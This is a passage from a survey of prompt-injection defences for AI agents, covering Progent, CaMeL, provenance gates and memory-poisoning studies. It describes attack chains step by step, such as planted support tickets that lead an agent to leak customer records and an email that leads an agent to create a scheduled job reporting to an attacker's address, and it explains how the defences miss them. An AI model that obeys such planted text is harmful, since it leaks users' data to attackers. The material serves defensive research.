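When a user makes a request, Conseca gives a language model the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the names of the user's files. The model writes a policy stating which tools the agent may use for this task and with what arguments, and gives a reason for each rule. The model never receives the text of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't affect the policy. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy and sends the agent the reason for any refusal.

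In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The model writes a rule that lets the agent send an email only if it is from Alice, goes to addresses at her company, and has the word "urgent" in the subject line. Another rule forbids deleting email.

The code applies these rules exactly, but the rules are rough. A sensible reply with a different subject line would fail the check. The recipient rule only checks that the company's domain appears somewhere in the address, so some outside addresses would pass.

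Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a Conseca prototype on 20 office tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro running the agent. Across five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed about as many, 12.2, under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

The security test used one planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security flaws. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. One planted email is weak evidence of security, but the exception illustrates a limit of writing the policy beforehand. When the user tells the agent to act on what it reads, the policy has to either allow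 a wide range of actions or block the work.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit. They also note that Conseca judges each action separately, so it can't stop an agent from sending one permitted email after another until it floods someone's inbox.

Geambasu and colleagues propose doing most of the work outside the session. Software agents would design, test and attack a reusable workflow for each common kind of task, and many users would then share it. For the Airbnb request, a mail program could show a booking button next to recommendations that link to a trusted booking site. An attacker who fooled the classifier behind the button could only make the button appear in the wrong place, and the user would still have to click it.

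The paper presents this as a vision and doesn't test whether such workflows would be more secure or cheap enough to build. The sketched workflow also wouldn't complete the booking in the paper's example, because a Drive link doesn't lead to a trusted booking site. It would fail safely, but the user would have to make the booking by hand.

### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also have a language model write a policy for each task, but they let the policy change after every tool result. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions on the arguments. It can also specify a fallback, which is what happens when Progent blocks a call. A policy for the support desk might contain these rules, in slightly simplified notation:

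```
allow read_ticket   when { ticket == 4812 }
allow read_customer when { customer == "C-207" }
allow send_email    when { to == "ana@client.example" }
      fallback return "This recipient is not permitted."
```

When the agent tries to call send_email, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the call's arguments against their conditions. As with Cedar, the call passes only if an allow rule matches and no forbid rule does. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

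The fallback can end the session, ask the user what to do or return an error message to the agent. By default, Progent returns a message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's original request. This gives the agent a chance to drop a planted instruction and continue with its real task.

Developers can build Progent into an agent as a library. Users can instead run it as a proxy, without changing the agent's code, by routing the agent's model and MCP traffic through it. The proxy receives the user's request as well as the tool calls, unlike most gateways on tool traffic. Like those gateways, it can't check built-in tools that bypass MCP, but the library version can.

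### Narrower and wider policies

The language model first writes a starting policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, Progent updates the policy in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether the call could have produced information that matters for permissions. It receives the request and the call but not the result, so planted text can't influence this decision.
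2. If the answer is yes, a language model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ allows and the old policy P doesn't. If no such call exists, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies the narrower policy automatically. If the solver finds one, the new policy is wider and needs approval.

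If the current policy lets the agent email anyone, an update that permits only Ana's address narrows it. If the current policy permits only Ana's address, an update that adds Bob's widens it. Replacing Ana's address with Bob's also counts as widening, because the agent could not email Bob before.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow. A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the updates, but it can't add a permission unless a person or an automated system approves it.

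In the Airbnb example, Progent could start by allowing the agent to search for Bob's email. After the agent reads it, the updater could propose allowing the agent to open the linked document. The solver would classify this as widening the agent's permissions, and the agent could continue if the change were approved, whereas Conseca has no equivalent step.

The protection now depends on how proposed updates are approved. Bob's email and an attacker's email would both reach the updater as tool results, and either could lead it to propose access to a Drive document. The solver can determine that the new policy allows more than the old one, but not whether the user would want that. If Progent accepts every proposal, text from an email can change the rules meant to limit its influence, which reopens the data channel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)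 makes this objection to Progent's updates.

### Variant A under Progent

In variant A, an attacker plants text in a support ticket to get the agent to send customer records to an outsider. The employee's request doesn't contain the customer's address, so the policy writer has to decide how much to allow before anyone has looked up that address.

A loose starting policy might let the agent read any customer's record and email any address. If the updater works well, it restricts read_customer to the customer on the ticket, and then send_email to the address in that customer's record. Progent would then block an email to the outsider. But the planted text might cause the updater to leave the policy unchanged or to restrict send_email to the outsider's address. The solver would accept either outcome because neither adds a permission, so the records could still leave without violating monotonic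 confinement.

A tight starting policy might allow only read_ticket. The agent then needs wider permissions to look up the customer and send the reply. If Progent denies all wider permissions, the attack fails, but the customer gets no answer. If it approves them all, a fooled updater can add the outsider's address. If the employee decides, stopping the attack depends on the employee noticing that the proposed address is wrong, which is harder when it resembles the customer's.

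A company could have its own code make this decision instead of the updater or the employee. The code would approve an address only if it matches the record of the customer on the ticket. AgentCore's session rules can make a similar comparison. This works because the company knows in advance where the right address is stored. It has no such record for the Airbnb request, and Bob's email is the only evidence that the agent should open the document.

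Progent would do little against variant B, because the rule for send_email doesn't restrict the email's body. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel.

### Results with GPT-4o

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as much of its work as before. On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. This second drop means less because the benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* showed. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

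In these tests, Progent automatically approved every wider policy. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. It also means that the headline figures don't measure the benefit of monotonic confinement, since the solver's verdict never stopped an update. They mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote and updated policies, and the exact enforcement of those policies. A separate comparison on AgentDojo varied the approval setting:

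| Setting | Treatment of a wider policy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The starting policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Deny all | Progent applies only narrower policies | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all | Progent applies every new policy | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person checks the starting policy and every wider one | 0% |

The fixed starting policy accounted for most of the protection. Attackers gained little from automatic approval, perhaps because many AgentDojo requests state clearly what the agent should do, which leaves few reasons to widen the policy. The zero for human review largely follows from Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would refuse to add a malicious address and would never allow payments to just anyone. Real employees who approve requests all day may be less careful.

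Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo widened the existing policy, which suggests that approvals would be rare. But the AgentDojo set-up also had a fixed rule allowing non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the agent seldom needed permission to look something up. If that rule covered Drive, the agent could open Bob's document without approval. It could also open documents an attacker pointed it to, and the GitHub leak began with permitted reads of this kind.

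If a support desk sends 500 replies a day and each involves two policy updates, employees would have to review 6% of those updates, or 60 requests a day. A desk with tight starting policies would have far more, because almost every reply would need a wider policy.

When other models wrote the policies and the agent stayed on GPT-4o, security was similar, with attack success below 5% in every case. Progent also helped agents that already resisted injection, cutting attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for one running on Claude Sonnet 4.

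Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the updater. Two planted text meant to make the updater grant the permissions the attack needed, and the third used an automated tool that searches for effective injections. With automatic approval still on, these attacks raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. An attack with a large budget, such as the 800-query search that broke the filters, would be a harder test.

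### A reproduction on a small open model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ran the agent and wrote its policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attack in its environment, and ran every pair three times. Progent could widen its policies during the runs.

Their adaptive attack tried to get the updater to add the attacker's action to the policy. The planted text presented that action as a routine step that someone had already authorized.

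| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording aimed at the updater was less effective against the agent. If so, the 2.6% may be due as much to the weak attack as to Progent's defence.

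The adaptive attack did better in Banking, where the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. This difference is larger than either of the standard deviations Narisetty and colleagues report, although they describe it as within one standard deviation. Both rates represent few successes, about four and eight in 216 attempts (72 attack cases in each of three runs).

The loss of useful work is clearer. Average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, so the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks. In Workspace, it completed half as many, although no attack there had succeeded even without a defence. Progent also used about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a language model had to write the first policy and then check after each tool call whether the policy needed updating.

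Shi and colleagues had found little loss of utility with GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B may have written worse policies, and a stronger policy writer might recover much of the lost utility. The reproduction can't separate the two effects, because the same small model did both jobs.

The study is also preliminary in other ways. It used a single template for the adaptive attack and didn't include attacks that stay within the agent's existing permissions. No outside reviewers had assessed it. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in Progent doing well. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show that Progent would withstand a stronger attacker.

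### Open-ended tasks and over-blocking

AgentDojo is a fairly easy test for a policy written from the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that have to change their plans as they work. It has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases across shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of the text the agent reads contains helpful third-party instructions that it should follow to complete its task, so a defence can't do well by ignoring every instruction in a tool result.

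*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, sorts these 60 tasks by how much the request leaves open. The request leaves the choice of action open in 12 tasks and some of the arguments open in 30. It specifies everything in the other 18. For the 42 tasks with something left open, a policy writer that has only the request must guess, allow too much or wait for more information.

Li and colleagues tested Progent on this benchmark, along with CaMeL and DRIFT, another system in which a language model writes the rules. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Li's team found that the defences had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work. The most extreme case was CaMeL, with its fixed plan, which *AutoDojo* reports stopped every attack in these tests but completed no tasks, whichever model it used. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written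 for each environment, so its failure to complete any tasks may be partly due to the work of adapting it to a new benchmark.

These results make AgentDojo's low approval rate a poor guide to open-ended work. When a task depends on instructions from other people, the agent will need new permissions more often, and those instructions will be harder to distinguish from an attack. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. If the user is asked to approve each action, an attacker can also try to deceive the user.

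### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Progent's policy can change after each step, but each rule describes only one call at a time. The rules can't directly express a condition such as "email this customer only if the agent has not opened another customer's record". The updater would have to detect that the agent had opened the other record and remove the permission to send the email. Several proposals from 2026 put such conditions in the rules.

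Developers already seem to want permissions that change during a task. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files that open-source projects write for their coding agents. It found that the permissions in these files often depend on the order of steps or the current state of the work, and are rarely a fixed list of tools. For example, a rule might let an agent publish code only after the tests have passed.

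*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of the session's messages, tool calls and results, with links between events where one may have depended on another. Users write rules in Datalog, a logic language for deriving facts from other facts, or write them in ordinary language and have a program translate them. Before each action, FORGE derives the relevant facts from the graph and permits the action only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it. This calculation always finishes because the rules are in Datalog.

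On the support desk, a FORGE rule could block an email to any customer once the agent has read someone else's record. This would stop variant A even when the attacker is a customer with a valid address, which a check on the recipient would miss. It would also block a legitimate reply if the agent had looked up a second customer's record to compare a fault.

The links between events could make the rule more precise, but only if they are accurate. A language model reads its whole context before each call, so almost any earlier result may have influenced the next action. FORGE will block too much if it links everything, and an attack can get through if it misses a real influence. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that an attacker could lead the agent through a series of permitted steps to a harmful result. Their comparison of defences lists no reported cost for FORGE.

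*Agenra* (2026) focuses on whether the enforcement program is correct. It offers an enforcement core with machine-checked proofs and a language for rules that depend on earlier events. Like Cedar's, these proofs cover how the program applies the rules, not whether the rules are right.

The most recent proposal covers goals that an agent sets for itself. During a long job, an agent may divide the task into smaller goals, replace one that has failed or hand one to another agent. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires authorization for each such change. A contract for the original task defines which sequences of actions are acceptable. After each action, a monitor determines which continuations the contract still permits, and a new goal can take effect only if its planned actions fit within them.

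The paper proves that the agent can't exceed the original contract by inventing goals, provided that its assumptions hold. These include that every protected action passes through the monitor and that each goal comes in a structured form that the monitor can compare with the contract. The researchers also checked a working implementation within fixed limits, planted faults in it and compared it with six other mechanisms. They measured its overhead on their own machine and make no claim about its performance in a large deployment.

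This design lets an agent change its plan without gaining authority, which is a stricter aim than Progent's. In the Airbnb example, the agent could take on the new goal of opening Bob's document if the original contract allowed it to follow links in Bob's email. If the contract covered only mail and bookings, the monitor would block this, and the user would have to extend the contract or open the document themselves.

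## Always-on agents: injections stored for a later session

Progent and the monitors that use session history work within one task or session. Many agents now run for weeks and carry information between sessions in notes, files, scheduled jobs and procedures they write for themselves. An attacker who gets text into one of these doesn't need to be present when it takes effect.

On the support desk, a planted ticket could lead the agent to save a note saying that customer reports should also go to an outside address. The next day, an employee asks the agent to email a customer report to a colleague. The new session contains no ticket, and the note looks like part of the agent's own records. The two-bit monitor wouldn't stop the email, because it set its bit for untrusted data in the earlier session and starts the new one with that bit at 0.

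### What an always-on agent keeps

OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the *MATRA* threat model, runs continuously on its owner's computer with the owner's access. It stores its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that a file of long-term facts and preferences enters the model's input in every private session, and that daily logs hold running notes. When a session nears the model's input limit, OpenClaw silently prompts the model to save anything worth keeping before older text is compressed.

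The agent can also write skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for jobs it expects to repeat. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that these scripts run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them. Scheduled jobs start even when no one is present.

### Where planted text waits and where it acts

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses the term "sleeper channel" for an injection that persists in an agent's storage and takes effect later with no further help from the attacker. The attacker can be anyone the owner doesn't personally trust but whose text the agent is allowed to read, such as a stranger who sends an email or a member of a group chat. The paper classifies these attacks by where the text is stored and how far from its point of entry it takes effect. Each attack combines one entry from each column below, not necessarily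 from the same row.

| Where the text waits | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| M1: the current session's context | C0: same channel, same session |
| M2: long-term memory | C1: same channel, later session |
| M3: a skill the agent wrote | C2: another channel, such as email instead of chat |
| M4: a file on the computer | C3: on another person, such as one of the owner's contacts |
| M5: a scheduled job or similar trigger | C4: in another program, outside the agent |

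Earlier research had covered two of the 25 combinations: ordinary injection (M1 with C0) and memory poisoning (M2 with C1). Five can't occur. Maloyan and Namiot leave another 14 out of scope and describe one attack for each of the remaining four. In one, a group chat member gets the agent to write a skill that later runs in the owner's private session, though this requires a setting that is off by default in OpenClaw. In another, the agent follows a web page's advice and edits a configuration file, which then runs whenever the owner opens a terminal.

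### From an email to a scheduled job

The attack that Maloyan and Namiot trace most fully ends in a scheduled job. They follow it through OpenClaw's source code as it stood on 27 April 2026:

1. A stranger emails the owner a tip about a daily health check. The tip includes a web address that should receive the results.
2. The agent summarizes the email and saves a note that includes the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
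4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the address.
5. The scheduler runs the job every day and contacts the attacker's address.

OpenClaw reserves the scheduling tool for the owner, which stops a stranger from creating a job directly. That restriction doesn't help here because the owner asked for the job, and the agent becomes a confused deputy for the stranger.

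Suppose a gateway covered every tool the agent has, including the built-in ones. Its log would look roughly like this:

| Event | Log entry | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | A read of the owner's mailbox | Reading mail is part of the agent's job |
| The agent saves the note | A write to memory | The agent saves notes every day |
| The agent finds the note | A memory search | The search matches the owner's request |
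| The agent creates the job | A scheduling call with a web address | The owner may schedule jobs and asked for this one |
| The job runs | A request to that address | It matches a job the owner created |

The job is suspicious because a stranger chose the address, but no single log entry shows this. An investigator could find the email afterwards by searching the log for the address. To stop the job before it ran, the gateway would have to keep the sender's identity attached to the address for days, even after the agent had summarized the email. AgentCore's temporal rules can't do this, because they apply only within one session.

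OpenClaw also has an approval feature, which *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as holding high-risk calls until a person authorizes them. However, Maloyan and Namiot found that it covers shell commands but not the scheduler, and that it evaluates a command without checking where the command's data came from.

They also ran a small test of the last step, giving an unnamed leading model the saved note, OpenClaw's warning about untrusted content and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created a valid job with the attacker's address. In a two-stage version, the attacker got the desired result in 7 of 10 trials. The high rate isn't surprising, since the owner had asked for the job described in the email and a model that refused would have failed the owner.

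### How often stored injections take effect

Larger studies have measured separately how often agents save injected instructions and how often they later act on them. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in material that a personal assistant reads, then started new sessions without that material. They ran 30 attacks aimed at the agent's list of scheduled tasks and 36 aimed at its long-term memory. The table gives the share of all attempts in which the agent saved the instruction, and in which it acted on it in the first and fifth later sessions.

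| Model | Tasks: saved | Acted on, first | Acted on, fifth | Memory: saved | Acted on, first | Acted on, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
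| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved a planted instruction. Once they had saved it, they usually acted on it. The effect hardly faded, as the drops in the scheduled-task columns amount to one or two attacks out of 30. Only GLM-5 acted on fewer than half of its poisoned memories, because it often asked for confirmation before contacting an unfamiliar address.

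The set-up probably raised these rates. The runtime, Nanobot, adds the memory file to the model's standing instructions and tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking. Every later request in the memory tests was also on a relevant topic, so the researchers treat those rates as an upper bound. On a second runtime, Hermes, attacks through memory succeeded less often on all four models tested. With Qwen3-235B, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. Hermes scans memory for attack patterns, but its scanner flagged none of the 89 planted files. The researchers credit the models' own caution for the drop.

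Consumer products are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents written to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. With a built-in memory tool, six models stored false preferences or beliefs in 64% to 99.8% of cases. The rate for memories meant to change an agent's actions ranged from 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4).

The team then took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. This confirms that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would work. Over the whole chain, from document to changed behaviour, agents took the attacker's action in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the false memory, and in at most 5% when it was unrelated.

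Better standing instructions helped less once attackers adapted to them. On Kimi K2.6, an optimized warning cut the storage rate of false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but attacks revised to counter the warning raised it to 64.6%.

Filtering each record as the agent saves it can also miss attacks that spread harmful content over several records. *MemPoison* (2026), which found corruption rates of 55% to 67% in tests of ten agents without defences, includes some attacks of this kind. Each record is plausible by itself, and the attack does harm only when the agent retrieves the records together.

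Deleting the original record may not end an attack either. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one poisoned tool result into the first session of a long series and followed it through five memory systems. When an agent acted on the poisoned memory, it sometimes saved a new record of what it had done. With attacks tuned to each memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned text included at least one of these new records.

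These tuned attacks changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 30% to 71% of runs, depending on the memory system. The share of runs affected was lower when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several domains, ranging from zero with the memory system Letta to 45% with Memora.

### The provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot's proposed gate lets the agent save a stranger's text but limits what the text can later cause. The runtime labels incoming content with its source (the channel, the person and the device) and keeps the labels outside the text, where the model can't edit them. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust.

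In simplified notation, let S(x) be the set of sources recorded for an item x. If the model produces a new item from x₁ to xₙ, the runtime gives it all their sources:

S(new) = S(x₁) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ)

The gate allows a consequential action a only if S(a) ⊆ T, where T is the set of trusted sources, or if the owner has approved that exact action. Consequential actions include sending messages, contacting websites, changing files or scheduled jobs, running shell commands, and creating, loading or running skills. The gate refuses any other operation that changes something. Read literally, this rule would also stop the agent from saving notes, because the paper's list of permitted kinds of action leaves out memory writes. But the paper's worked example assumes that the agent can save a labelled note.

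In the health check attack, the note carries the stranger's label. When the agent retrieves the note, the scheduling call gets both the stranger's label and the owner's, and the gate refuses the call. The owner can then approve the job on a separate device that displays the full action, including the web address. The approval works once, expires after a set time and applies only to that action, so the agent can't reuse it for a job with a different address.

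As with Progent's approvals, the owner has to notice that the address is wrong. That is hard here, because an owner who has just asked for the health check expects an approval request and may not know the right address. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may overlook details in a long request.

A weaker version of the design shows the labels to the model and relies on it to refuse. OpenClaw already marks outside content in a similar way. When Xu, Wang and colleagues had the runtime mark stored text as untrusted, the agents saved fewer planted instructions but acted on those already in storage about as often as they did without the marks. This supports putting the decision in code outside the model. A stricter version of the gate adds a signed list of the actions each skill may attempt and applies the Rule of Two to skills.

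### Keeping labels through a paraphrase

A label on an email may not help once the model has rewritten the email in its own words. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewriting hides the source. When a small model wrote memories for cases based on AgentDojo, 99% of the memories from attack cases presented outside text as the user's history or an established procedure. Only 8.3% led to the harmful action in the test, so counting successful attacks would have missed most of the problem. Ordinary summarizing can also lose the source. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that five of nine coding agents discard the record of who wrote what before they summarize a long conversation.

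Maloyan and Namiot reply that the gate treats everything the model writes, including the text of a tool call, as a product of everything in the model's context, so it doesn't need to determine which words came from which source. A paraphrase of the stranger's email therefore has the stranger's label even if no word of the original remains. Summaries inherit labels in the same way.

This answers the objection, but it makes the labels very broad. Once the agent reads one untrusted item, every consequential action in the rest of the session needs approval. This is close to Biba's rule with endorsement by the owner, so a support desk would again need approval for every reply.

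Memory could spread the problem to sessions that read no outside content. OpenClaw loads its whole long-term memory file into each private session, so one note based on a stranger's email would make every such session untrusted from the start. To avoid this, OpenClaw would have to retrieve notes selectively and keep a separate label for each.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a narrower rule. Their gate matches the arguments of a tool call, such as an account or a web address, to particular saved memories and judges the call by the least trusted match, so unrelated memories don't affect the decision. The rule could miss a memory that persuades the agent to make a call but supplies none of its arguments.

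With complete records, their gate stopped every unauthorized high-risk action and allowed every confirmed one in the main tests. The set-up made this almost certain, because all the legitimate high-risk actions had a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks did. The tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 81.4%. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

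### The formal guarantee and what exists so far

Maloyan and Namiot give a short proof that every consequential action their gate allows either depends only on trusted sources or has a fresh approval from the owner for that exact action. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- Every read and write of the agent's data passes through one of ten checkpoints. Five record sources and five decide on actions.
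- Only the component that receives incoming content can set its source label.
- The runtime can list everything that may have influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
- Approvals arrive through a hardware-protected channel that the model can't write to.
- Nobody can forge an approval.
- Each approval works only once, even if two actions request it at the same moment.
- Two different actions can't produce the same digital fingerprint, which the gate uses to match approvals to actions.

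The assumption about checkpoints is the hardest to meet. A skill's script could change files without passing through a checkpoint, so the researchers require a sandbox around the agent. The proof also doesn't show that an approved action is safe.

Most of the design exists only as a specification. Maloyan and Namiot have written the gate's decision code and a test program with five of the ten checkpoints, enough to cover the route from email through memory to a scheduled job. The test program blocks the attacker's job and permits one that comes only from the owner. It uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw and isn't part of the released software. The checkpoints for creating and loading skills, running shell commands, writing files and sending data out are still missing.

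The code comes with 42 tests, 13 of which only check that the cited lines are present in OpenClaw's source. The paper doesn't measure how many attacks the gate would stop in daily use or how much legitimate work it would block. The researchers have registered a plan for a larger study, with at least 200 runs per condition, 50 harmless turns between planting an injection and triggering it, attackers who adapt, and 50 ordinary tasks to measure how the gate affects legitimate work.

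### Separate zones for outside claims

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on a working agent, OpenClaw. It divides the agent's memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside content and saves claims from it in the untrusted zone. The processes that plan and carry out the user's tasks can't read that zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only if the claim agrees with the policy and with what is already in the trusted zone.

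Across four attack scenarios and four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with the zones. The agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 defended trials. None of 30 attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded. The prototype separates the processes by giving each its own context and list of tools, but the operating system doesn't enforce the separation, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker broke out of a process.

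With the zones, the owner doesn't have to approve every action, but the planner can lack information it needs. In the health check example, the planner's input would show that the owner wants the check but wouldn't include the address from the email. The gatekeeper could release the address only if it had something trusted to compare it with. It probably wouldn't have that for a service the owner has never used, so the owner would have to supply the address.

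## CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

ZoneClaw keeps outside claims away from the process that plans the agent's work. Willison (2023) proposed a similar separation three years earlier, using two language models, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, builds on that proposal by writing a whole program for the task before any model reads a ticket or an email. This gives a stronger guarantee than a filter or a per-call rule can, but a company can't get it by putting a proxy in front of an existing agent.

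### The Dual LLM pattern and its gap

In Willison's pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Developers should assume that an attacker may take over this model at any moment. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between the two models and stores results under names such as $VAR1.

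Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions in the email can't reach it. Willison allows the controller to pass it an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can verify that answer, such as a category from a fixed list.

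Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. The CaMeL researchers then found a security gap in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the gap with their example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then takes only the steps the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

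### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe how it handles a request:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without features such as open-ended loops.
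2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables that the planner never reads.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and states the type of value it expects, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. In CaMeL, these are tags that record the value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter also records which values were used to produce which others.
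5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows the call or denies it with a reason.

For the support desk, suppose that read_ticket also returns a customer number, which the company's own software assigns to the ticket. An employee asks the agent to email the customer on ticket 4812 a fix for the fault. The planner could write this program:

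```
ticket   = read_ticket(4812)
customer = read_customer(ticket.customer_number)
reply    = ask_quarantined_model(
               "Write a fix for the fault in [ticket.messages]",
               returns = text)
send_email(recipient = customer.email,
           subject   = "Your support ticket",
           body      = reply)
```

The tags on its values would look like this:

| Value | Source | Trusted |
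|---|---|---|
| ticket.customer_number | The company's ticket software | Yes |
| ticket.messages | Anyone who can write to the ticket | No |
| customer.email | The customer database | Yes |
| reply | The quarantined model, using the messages | No |
| The subject line | The program itself | Yes |

### Variants A and B under CaMeL

In variant A, only the quarantined model reads the planted request for customer records, and it can't call a tool. It can put any text in the reply, but the interpreter still makes the same three tool calls and sends the email to the address in the customer's record. The reply can't contain other customers' records because the quarantined model never received them. CaMeL also stops the version in which the attacker is a customer, because planted text can't add a second call to read_customer. The AgentCore rule that compared addresses would have allowed that attack.

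A slightly different program would bring back the gap. If customers often ask for a reply at another address, the planner might have the quarantined model extract the address from the messages. Planted text could supply the outsider's address, and the type check would accept it because it is a valid email address. But the interpreter would have tagged the address as coming from the ticket, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient could still refuse the call or ask the employee. Another policy could use the tags for permitted readers to block sending a customer's data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

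Variant B is harder to stop. The planted text makes the quarantined model include a harmful link in the reply. The recipient is correct, so a policy that checks only the recipient allows the email. A policy that requires a trusted email body would block the link, but it would also block every legitimate reply that draws on the customer's description of the fault.

The outcome therefore depends on which arguments the policy covers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL's approach mathematically, gives an example policy that requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. That policy would stop variant B but let a redirected email through.

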